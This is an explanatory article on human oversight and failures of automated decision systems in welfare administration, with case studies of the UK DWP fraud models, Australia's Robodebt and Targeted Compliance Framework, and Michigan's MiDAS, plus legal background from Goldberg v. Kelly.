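# Human oversight, failure and piloting of AI systems in public administration

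## How governments automate decisions, and where people come in

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, who must repay one, whose file to investigate and which applications to reject. In many countries, software now does part of this work. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI) in the narrow sense of programs that learn patterns from data, but much of it is older and simpler. People still take part as caseworkers, managers and appeal judges, and governments often describe them as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well they protect claimants depends on the stage at which they become involved and on what happens to the claimant in the meantime.

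Human oversight means that people can understand, check, override and stop an automated system, either in individual cases or as a whole. Overriding means deciding against the system's output. In automated decision-making, software makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. In decision support, software gives an official a score, flag, summary or recommendation, and the official decides.

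The distinction between decision support and automated decision-making is clear on paper but may be less clear in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an example from Poland, where the public employment service used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The system was formally decision support, but it worked in a way that was close to automated decision-making. The EDPS therefore recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the authority should treat the system as if it were operating by itself.

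### Four kinds of system

A program with fixed rules follows steps that someone wrote in advance, such as paying a grant if the applicant is a pensioner and has an electricity bill. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a lecture he gave as a judge of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) classes such programs as automated decision-making but not as AI. One of his examples is Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, which falls as a claimant's monthly earnings rise. The regulations counted all pay received within each monthly period, so when a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid on another day, two salaries could fall in one period and sharply reduce that period's benefit. The government argued that it needed simple inputs to automate awards for millions of people, but in the Johnson case of 2020 the Court of Appeal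 held the arrangement irrational.

Data matching compares records about one person in two or more databases and flags mismatches. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, used 51 freedom-of-information requests to work out how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, checks claims against records from other public agencies, a credit reference company and banks. A mismatch may result from fraud, an old address or two people having the same name.

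A machine-learned score estimates how closely a new case resembles past cases that turned out badly. A program derives the rule for calculating the score from many past cases with known outcomes, so no person wrote the rule, and often nobody can state it. The authority chooses a threshold, and cases that score above it go to staff.

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to ordinary sentences. An authority might use one to summarise a file, draft a letter or answer the public's questions. Sales warns that chatbots can mislead, misread a question or fail to pass a complicated case to a person. Errors are hard to see because a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter reads as smoothly as one that mentions it.

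These systems fail in different ways, but the official who checks them is in much the same position each time. She receives a finished result based on data she did not collect and produced by steps she cannot repeat in the minutes she has. In the Johnson case, an official who rechecked the sums would have found them correct, because the fault was in the rule. To disagree with a result, she needs a fact that it leaves out, and the time and authority to act on that fact. Any error she does face probably also affects many other results that she will never see.

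### One claim, from application to appeal

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. A machine-learning model scores the requests for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the steps a request goes through.

At the application stage the claimant enters her details, and a member of staff could still help her get them right. DWP once required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The model and other controls now let the department reserve that attention for selected cases. DWP also uses data matching at this stage. Currie and Spring describe one DWP team that checks new claims and another, the Risk Review Team, that uses matching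 on claims already in payment.

The model then uses the claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. No person acts at this step, but people have already chosen the past cases the model learns from and the score at which a request counts as high risk, and those choices determine much of the outcome. Ferrari Zumbini argues in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a 2026 comparative law study, that officials increasingly exercise their discretion in advance, through the design of the algorithm.

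A high score sends the request to a DWP employee, who looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines it. This is called having a human in the loop, because a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The department states that the model therefore makes no automated decisions, but it also compares these requests with others that it approves automatically, so the statement is true only of the flagged ones. The rest can have at most a human on the loop, someone who monitors the system as it acts and can intervene. This is a reasonable division of labour, since an automatic approval takes nothing from the claimant. However, a reviewer who sees only flagged cases learns nothing about the fraud that the model missed.

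Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. DWP tries to prevent this by not showing employees the risk score or telling them that a model made the referral. It also mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group. How well this hides the model's referrals must depend on the share of requests chosen at random, which the record does not give.

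The department then decides on the advance and notifies the claimant. A refused claimant can apply for another advance, and the refusal does not by itself end her claim to Universal Credit. Because of the blinding, an employee does not know when a model picked the case and so cannot tell the claimant. She has only a general statement in the department's privacy policy that the department may use AI to process data.

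Someone who is refused can appeal in the ordinary way, with no special procedure for the model. The appeal tests only the refusal, not whether the model should have selected the case for review. Someone whom the model flagged and the reviewer then cleared has nothing to appeal against, so appeals are a poor way to find out whether the model flags too many innocent people of one age or nationality.

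In oversight of the system as a whole, people look at the pattern of outputs and can change the model or switch it off. For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, showed that the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. But for some age groups, it flagged more people and was right less often. Non-UK nationals were also more likely than UK nationals to be referred for a check. Staff then refused the two groups at equal rates, so a larger share of honest non-UK claimants went through the check. The department kept the model running and committed to retraining it.

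These figures are partly circular because DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refused payment. If the employee was wrong, the refusal still counts as a success, and the next version of the model may repeat the mistake because the model learns from past outcomes.

### Wrong flags: a worked example

A wrong flag is a correct claim that the system marks as suspect. Even a fairly accurate system produces many wrong flags when few claims are incorrect. In a hypothetical example, an authority has 100,000 claims, of which 3% are incorrect, and its software flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 5% of the correct ones. The software would then flag 2,400 incorrect claims and 4,850 correct ones.

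| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| All claims | 7,250 | 92,750 | 100,000 |

Two thirds of the people flagged (4,850 of 7,250) are entitled to their money, even though the software has not malfunctioned. Correct claims are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber 80% of the wrong ones.

This hypothetical system is still eleven times as good as picking claims at random, because 33% of its flags are right, compared with 3% of random picks. Such multiples can mislead. DWP says its advances model is three times as good as chance. The flags from a model like that would be right about 9% of the time if 3% of requests were fraudulent, and 60% of the time if 20% were.

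Suppose that a review takes four weeks, that the benefit is £100 a week and that people with wrong claims are entitled to nothing. If payment continues during the review, the state pays £960,000 to people who were not entitled to it, and may never get it back. If payment stops when a claim is flagged, the state keeps that sum but withholds £1.94 million from people who were entitled to it. It can repay them after the review, but that is too late for rent due in the first week.

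The order of the review and the benefit stop also changes how many people are harmed, even with the same software, reviewers and error rate. If reviewers confirm one in ten of the wrong flags, 485 entitled people lose their benefit when the review comes first. When the stop comes first, all 4,850 lose it, most of them for four weeks.

The safe default is what happens to a person while the system is in doubt or switched off. For a benefit already in payment, the obvious candidate is to keep paying. A safe default is a large part of graceful failure, in which a fault does limited harm and staff notice it quickly and can undo it. The default for an advance is different, because the claimant has no money yet and has to wait for it. DWP puts the median extra wait at one day for claimants whom the model flagged and staff then approved. That is short, but half of them waited at least that long,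 and the figure leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents whose benefits DWP had suspended while the Risk Review Team looked at their claims. According to a parliamentary answer later that year, which Currie and Spring cite, the department had by then suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221. A claim can stay suspended because it was false, because nobody has finished the review or because the claimant gave up, so the difference between the two figures is not a count of frauds.

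The share of wrong flags also depends on where an authority tries the system out. In a shadow run, the system scores real cases but its output affects no one. A pilot is live use on a limited number of cases for a limited time, after which the authority decides whether to stop, change or expand it. The expansion is called the rollout. DWP used a pilot to justify the mass use of an algorithm for Housing Benefit, which helps people pay their rent. In that pilot, two of every three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that after three years of live use the figure was one in three. Big Brother Watch is a campaign group critical of these systems, but the data came from DWP.

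Part of such a fall could occur because the pilot covered riskier claims than the full caseload. The hypothetical system above is right one time in three when 3% of claims are wrong. With the same 80% and 5% rates, it would be right two times in three if 11% of claims were wrong. A pilot on claims that risky would find the system right about twice as often as it would be on the full caseload, even if the measurements were correct. This may not be what happened with Housing Benefit, since the claims or the software may have changed in the meantime.

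### Why public decisions are different

Unlike a borrower, who can try another bank after a refusal, a benefit claimant has only one benefits ministry. Partly for that reason, public law gives claimants rights that customers seldom have: to know the reasons for a decision, to respond to them and to contest the result. Sales traces the right to a hearing to the idea that people see themselves as responsible agents who should take part in decisions about them. Public authorities still have these duties when they automate decisions, and Ferrari Zumbini finds a common core of them across otherwise different legal systems. French authorities must tell people when an individual decision rests on automated processing and explain the system's rules on request. Since 2017, Germany has allowed full automation only where the official has no discretion.

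The classic case on whether review should come before or after a decision takes effect is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which involved no automated system. In New York City, several people already reviewed a case before someone's welfare payments ended. A caseworker discussed the doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree. The recipient then received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask in writing for a higher official to review the decision. If that official also agreed, payment stopped. A full hearing came only afterwards, and recipients who won received back payment. The rules set a limit of ten working days for holding the hearing, but the authorities conceded that they did not meet it.

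*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the Michigan Law Review, describes the case of one woman who joined the lawsuit. Her aid was stopped before any hearing because her landlady had wrongly reported that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for the hearing. By then the landlord had evicted her and her four small children for unpaid rent, and the children had lost weight and fallen ill because there was too little money for food.

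The US Supreme Court held that a state must hold a hearing before it stops aid. Its main reason was that stopping aid during a dispute may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that having to find food makes it harder to contest the loss of aid. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the recipient must have timely notice with reasons, and a chance to speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official who took no part in the original determination must base the decision on the evidence and state the reasons. A state that keeps paying until its full hearing does not need a preliminary one.

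Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying money "that it does not owe" even to deliberate frauds, many of whom could never repay it. The majority accepted that the money was probably lost, but answered that prompt hearings would limit the amount. The Court judged this loss, which corresponds to the £960,000 in the worked example, to be the smaller harm. The ruling concerned only people already receiving welfare, whose survival depended on it. The Court accepted that officials may end some other government benefits without a prior hearing, and it did not decide what people applying for a first payment can demand.

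A hearing also settles only one case at a time. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms the people on her own list, but software with the same misreading applies it to the whole caseload. New York's officials pointed out in *Goldberg* that most recipients accept a termination without challenge, so the few who appeal can win while the fault stays in the software. The detection delay is the time between the first wrong decision and the authority's recognition of the fault. Every payment run during that delay adds to the work of redress, meaning correction, repayment and compensation for the people wrongly affected.

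## Robodebt: Australia removes the human check

Under the scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. This was automated decision-making, because the software's figure became a debt unless the recipient produced evidence against it. The software was not AI in the narrow sense, since it matched data and applied fixed rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme came about and why it lasted so long.

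### From an officer's check to the recipient's burden

Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services (DHS), pays people fortnightly, and recipients report what they earned each fortnight. The tax office has a record of what each person earned over the year. A mismatch between the two is a fair reason to investigate, but it does not prove an overpayment, because earnings count only in fortnights when the person was on benefits. Someone has to check payslips, bank statements or the employer's records to find out when the person earned the money.

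Before 2015, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. The new scheme left the checking to the recipient. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, describes how it worked. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited the recipient to show that she had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if she failed to do so.

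Failing to reply therefore counted against the recipient. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on Centrelink's files were supposed to exempt vulnerable people or get them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so in 2016 a person might need payslips from a casual job that had ended five years earlier. That year Parliament also abolished the six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

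The officers' time had also limited how many people the department could pursue, and that limit disappeared when they were removed. Shortly before Christmas 2016, DHS was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law society journal LSJ. Officers had reviewed about that many in a year.

### The averaging error

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight when spread evenly over all 26.

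| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported to Centrelink | no claim, so no report | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting | none | A$1,000 |

The software has assigned A$13,000 of her earnings to months when she earned nothing. It also understates her income in the months she worked, but that does not offset the error because she claimed no benefit then. How much she appears to owe depends on the income test. If, for example, the benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, these reductions would add up to a demand for A$5,850, although she had reported everything correctly.

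Rechecking the sums would not have revealed this, any more than in the Johnson case, but a single dated payslip would have.

Averaging is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It is particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People who move between work and benefits also tend to have uneven incomes, so the method was least reliable for the people it was meant to check. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, thought at the time that the government could not possibly have used it.

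### The scale and the repayments

An estimated 433,000 people received illegitimate debts totalling A$1.73 billion, or about A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A 2023 government statement, PM&C's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a broader count of more than 500,000 victims but does not break it down. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

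The government settled with victims twice. In 2020 it settled a class action brought the year before. According to TRT World, it agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people. The compensation averaged A$280 a person. The lawyers returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Of this, A$475 million goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

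AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law that would exempt the money from tax and income tests, so that compensation for a false debt does not reduce anyone's current benefit. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its share of the payout.

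### A pilot that left the method in place

The scheme did have a pilot, which Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, dates to early 2015. The agency says the first version was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG, or pay-as-you-go, is the system by which employers withhold income tax). The online version followed in September 2016. The word "manual" suggests that staff still handled the cases in the first version. If so, DHS can have learned little from the pilot about how recipients would cope alone with an online form.

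It is unclear what the pilot showed about accuracy, but DHS kept averaging and expanded the scheme. A pilot could have exposed the fault if someone had compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips. Counting the debts raised or the money recovered would have made the fault look like success, because a false debt paid out of fear adds to those figures just as a true one does.

In her preface, quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commissioner remarks on how rushed the implementation was. She recommends that the agency document the assumptions behind the savings it promises and test new programmes specifically for their effect on recipients.

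### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The earliest known warning dates from 2014, when the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The ministers who approved the scheme in March 2015 never saw this advice. The proposal before the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and it did not disclose the averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS general manager had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. However, it judged the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence and did not refer him for prosecution.

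Frontline staff had little influence. The 2023 government statement lists public servants among those whose concerns ministers dismissed or ignored for almost five years. The Labor government had reason to put this strongly, since it was describing its Liberal predecessors. But the Royal Commission also recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff and a process for managers to respond to what staff tell them. Once officers were taken out of individual cases, they also could no longer object in the ordinary way, by deciding a case differently.

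By the end of 2016 the press was attacking the scheme, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. DHS paused the process in January 2017 and hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems. DHS treated the criticism as being about recipients' experience of the rollout. That experience was part of the problem, but clearer letters could not correct a wrong debt, and DHS continued to use averaging after the pause.

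The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry the same month after a jump in complaints about debts. The Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) reports that the inquiry found problems with the system's transparency, usability and fairness. However, the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with the law, and DHS then resumed it.

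The Ombudsman had relied on what DSS told him. At a meeting on 16 January 2017, a senior DSS official failed to mention the 2014 advice. DSS later handed it over with new advice from 2017 and an explanation that amounted to the government's legal defence of the scheme. DSS said that DHS had changed how it would use averaging after DSS raised concerns in 2015, that DSS had then dropped its view that the law needed to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal.

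The Royal Commission called these statements false. The instructions given to the lawyers in 2014 showed that the lawyers had assessed essentially the scheme that went ahead, and officials had deliberately withheld those instructions from the Ombudsman. The 2017 advice was incorrect, and the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that the senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but again saw insufficient admissible evidence to prosecute. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. An outside overseer that depends on the agency for documents can therefore do harm, because mistakenly clearing the agency makes later complaints easier to dismiss.

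In June 2017, a Senate committee also recommended, in Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, that the department halt the process until it complied with the data-matching rules, and that it "resume full responsibility for calculating verifiable debts (including manual checking)". The recommendations were not binding, and the scheme continued.

Meanwhile, some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia reports "numerous" decisions at the tribunal's first level that rejected income averaging, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. To stop such decisions from going unnoticed, the Royal Commission told the agency to set up a system for bringing them to senior officials, and asked the tribunal's successor to publish first-level decisions that involve significant conclusions of law.

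In 2018 even the head of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel, but it continued for another year. Legal authority that the departments could not dismiss then ended it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

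The detection delay was more than four years if counted from the first debts in 2015, although DSS had legal advice about the fault before DHS raised any of them. The Royal Commission did not object to the recovery of real overpayments. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging "without other evidence" a patently unreliable way to determine entitlement. The Commission found that averaging did not follow the method of calculation in the Social Security Act and frequently produced wrong results.

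### Automated cancellations after Robodebt

A different fault was already affecting job seekers when the Royal Commission reported. Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system with fixed rules, to enforce the duties of unemployed people, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. This system is again not AI in the narrow sense. People who repeatedly miss their duties collect demerits and then penalties. At the third penalty they lose their payment and must wait four weeks and reapply.

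This process had a human in the loop. An official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment. That matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed the rule from the department "must" cancel to it "may" cancel. The official then also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse but still not deserve to lose a month's income.

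The software went on cancelling payments as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials never considered the new question and the system did not account for it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the framework, changed nothing because it believed that the amendment merely reflected existing practice. Quality checks also missed the error, perhaps because the checkers were comparing decisions with outdated procedures. Having an official in the loop gave no protection, because the system never referred to her the decision that the law required her to make.

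DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, 27 months after the law changed. The Ombudsman criticised the significant delay between identifying the error and pausing the cancellations, and DEWR did not brief his office until late November. Another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations after the July decision, under a separate provision that the secretary paused only in September. In March 2025 the department paused more penalties over failures affecting more than 10,000 people, according to the welfare body ACOSS (2025). In a review completed that June, the consultancy Deloitte found the computer system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

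The original fault involved 985 decisions about 964 people, far fewer than Robodebt, but the people affected were a vulnerable group. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. This is about A$1,445 each, roughly four weeks' benefit, so it can have covered little beyond the missing payments. As in Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on recipients, who had to retrieve old records to support any claim for compensation for further losses. The Ombudsman found this requirement neither fair nor reasonable, since the agency had made the error.

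In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR announced funding for compensation and for human decision-makers, who would consider matters such as the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. The next year its secretary, Simon Duggan, set out a staged return of the framework's powers in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Penalties for persistent failures would stay paused until those safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027. Two other powers came back on 26 October 2026: suspending people who refuse suitable work, and cancelling the payments of those who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks.

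Critics think DEWR has restarted payment cancellations too early. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) argues that the department has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions, and reports that people lost more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that have now returned. DEWR made the restart conditional on system tests, better guidance and additional safeguards. If the figure is right, the department has restarted cancellations on a far larger scale than those that first exposed the problem, and even a low error rate would affect many people.

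### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the decisions are made, and agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that a public body have the power to audit these systems. Publishing the rules might have helped most with Robodebt, because a welfare lawyer could have seen without technical training that dividing a casual worker's annual income by 26 doesn't show what the worker earned in each fortnight.

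Services Australia says that the government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the Commission's recommendations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The general law on automation has moved more slowly. In its August 2025 report, the Ombudsman's office still described the Attorney-General's Department as working on a whole-of-government approach.

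That unfinished work also delayed a safeguard that Parliament had already required. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services. DEWR had a draft, but after the Royal Commission reported, the secretary deferred it to keep it consistent with the coming general rules. The Ombudsman replied that issuing the protections framework and revising it later would have been much better than leaving people without it for three years. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, when cancellations under the automated framework resumed.

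## Michigan and the Netherlands: reviewers who did not catch the errors

Robodebt took officers out of the process, so nobody can say how many of its false debts they would have caught. Michigan offers some evidence, because the state later re-examined thousands of unemployment fraud findings, some made by software alone and some also handled by staff. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, officials reviewed files that a machine-learned model had selected, but nobody told them why it had chosen those files.

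### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on a $47 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system matched data and followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. In its opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Until August 2015 MiDAS also made automated fraud decisions, with no official involved. The opinion describes the process in detail, but it came before any trial, and the companies that worked on the system dispute parts of the claimants' accounts.

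MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers told the agency, for example about wages. The two could differ for innocent reasons. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

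When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she dealt with the agency online and 14 if she used paper. If she missed the deadline, the rules treated her silence as proof that she had knowingly misled the agency. The form did not warn her that failing to reply would count as fraud. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she indicated elsewhere on the form that she had made a mistake. The software could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from error.

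MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant then received two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid her, for example because she had left her job voluntarily. The other accused her of misleading the agency but did not say why it believed she had done so on purpose. The notices came with a list of overpayments and a demand that she repay the benefit plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal case, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

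She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted her federal and state tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages. Many people missed the deadline because they never saw the notices. The agency posted some to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and sent others to old addresses. It took almost $6,000 from one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, between May 2014 and July 2016, while letters to her were coming back as undeliverable. Mendyk later conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

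Appealing in time did not always stop the seizures. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman promptly protested a bill for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. In September it read the information he had submitted and found that he had been entitled to his benefits. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had ruled in 1970 that the government could not cut off welfare payments first and hear the recipient's case later. The Michigan agency acted in that order and also imposed a penalty.

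### The error rates with and without staff

The 93% error rate usually given for MiDAS as a whole comes from the first part of the state's review, which covered findings made by the software alone. Reviewers rejected 20,965 of the first 22,427 fraud findings they examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still used the 93% figure.

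The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the complete results of its review in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and separates those the computer had resolved from those it had started and then referred to an investigator.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
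|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The lower rate suggests that investigators did some good, but it is a poor measure of how much. The agency did not refer cases at random, and if it sent investigators the more suspicious files, more of those findings would have been right whatever the investigators did. Even at the lower rate, about 9,900 fraud findings did not hold up when reviewed, although a member of staff had been involved in each.

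A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that most people in the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The accusation and penalty against them were wrong, but some of the debt may have been real. The 93% is therefore the share of people in one batch who were wrongly labelled as frauds, and the share whose claims were entirely correct must have been lower.

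However, the agency's earlier figures cast doubt on how often it had established even the overpayment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. Robodebt involved the same error over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Employers were often unwilling to supply one, and without it the agency did not know whether the person had been overpaid.

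In another 15% of the reversals, involving roughly a thousand people, staff contacted the claimant and obtained information that the agency had lacked. A phone call or letter could have cleared these people in the first place if it had reached them.

### Why Michigan's staff did not correct the software

Staff who made fraud decisions used the same logic trees as the software. If a claimant had not returned the questionnaire, the trees required a finding of fraud, whether a person or the software applied them. An official who suspected that the claimant had moved house had no branch of the tree on which to record that. The companies argued in court that at least four of the five plaintiffs had no complaint about automation because human examiners had decided their cases. The judge replied that this missed the point, since the rules compelled the result either way.

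How much officials decided in some of these cases is also unclear. The system's log shows "batch" wherever the computer moved a case forward by itself. Employees had opened both fraud cases against another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, but the log shows that the computer moved each from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. The agency's representative testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, although the log shows "batch" for those too, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. If the agency's own witness could mistake a computer's decision for an examiner's, some of the cases the agency classed as involving staff may have involved very little human judgement.

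The figures in Cole's second case would have looked suspicious to anyone who read them. According to the agency, she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to the end of June 2014. Few people with irregular work earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 for each of those weeks and added a penalty of four times the total.

The agency had considered a decision-support design, suggested by its consultants, CSG Government Solutions, in which the software would only recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. But under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. In hindsight that reluctance looks like a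 useful check. If the agency had adopted both recommendations, examiners would have had good reason to let doubtful findings stand.

Missing records were also a problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press article, describes documents obtained by the newspaper that point to failures in moving data from the old mainframe into MiDAS. The new system also could not read faxed and scanned forms, which the agency kept in a separate archive, so a claimant who had answered every question on time could still appear not to have responded. In May 2014 CSG reported that staff working on older cases often could not find the original documents. By September, work on these cases made up a third of the agency's workload.

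### Who found the fault, and what Michigan repaid

Judges in Michigan's administrative courts saw the fault first. On 29 April 2014, one of them threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. Kester had told the agency that he had quit his job, and its representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. In July, another judge wrote that the system could not read the information claimants had sent in. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the launch and 15 months after the Kester decision.

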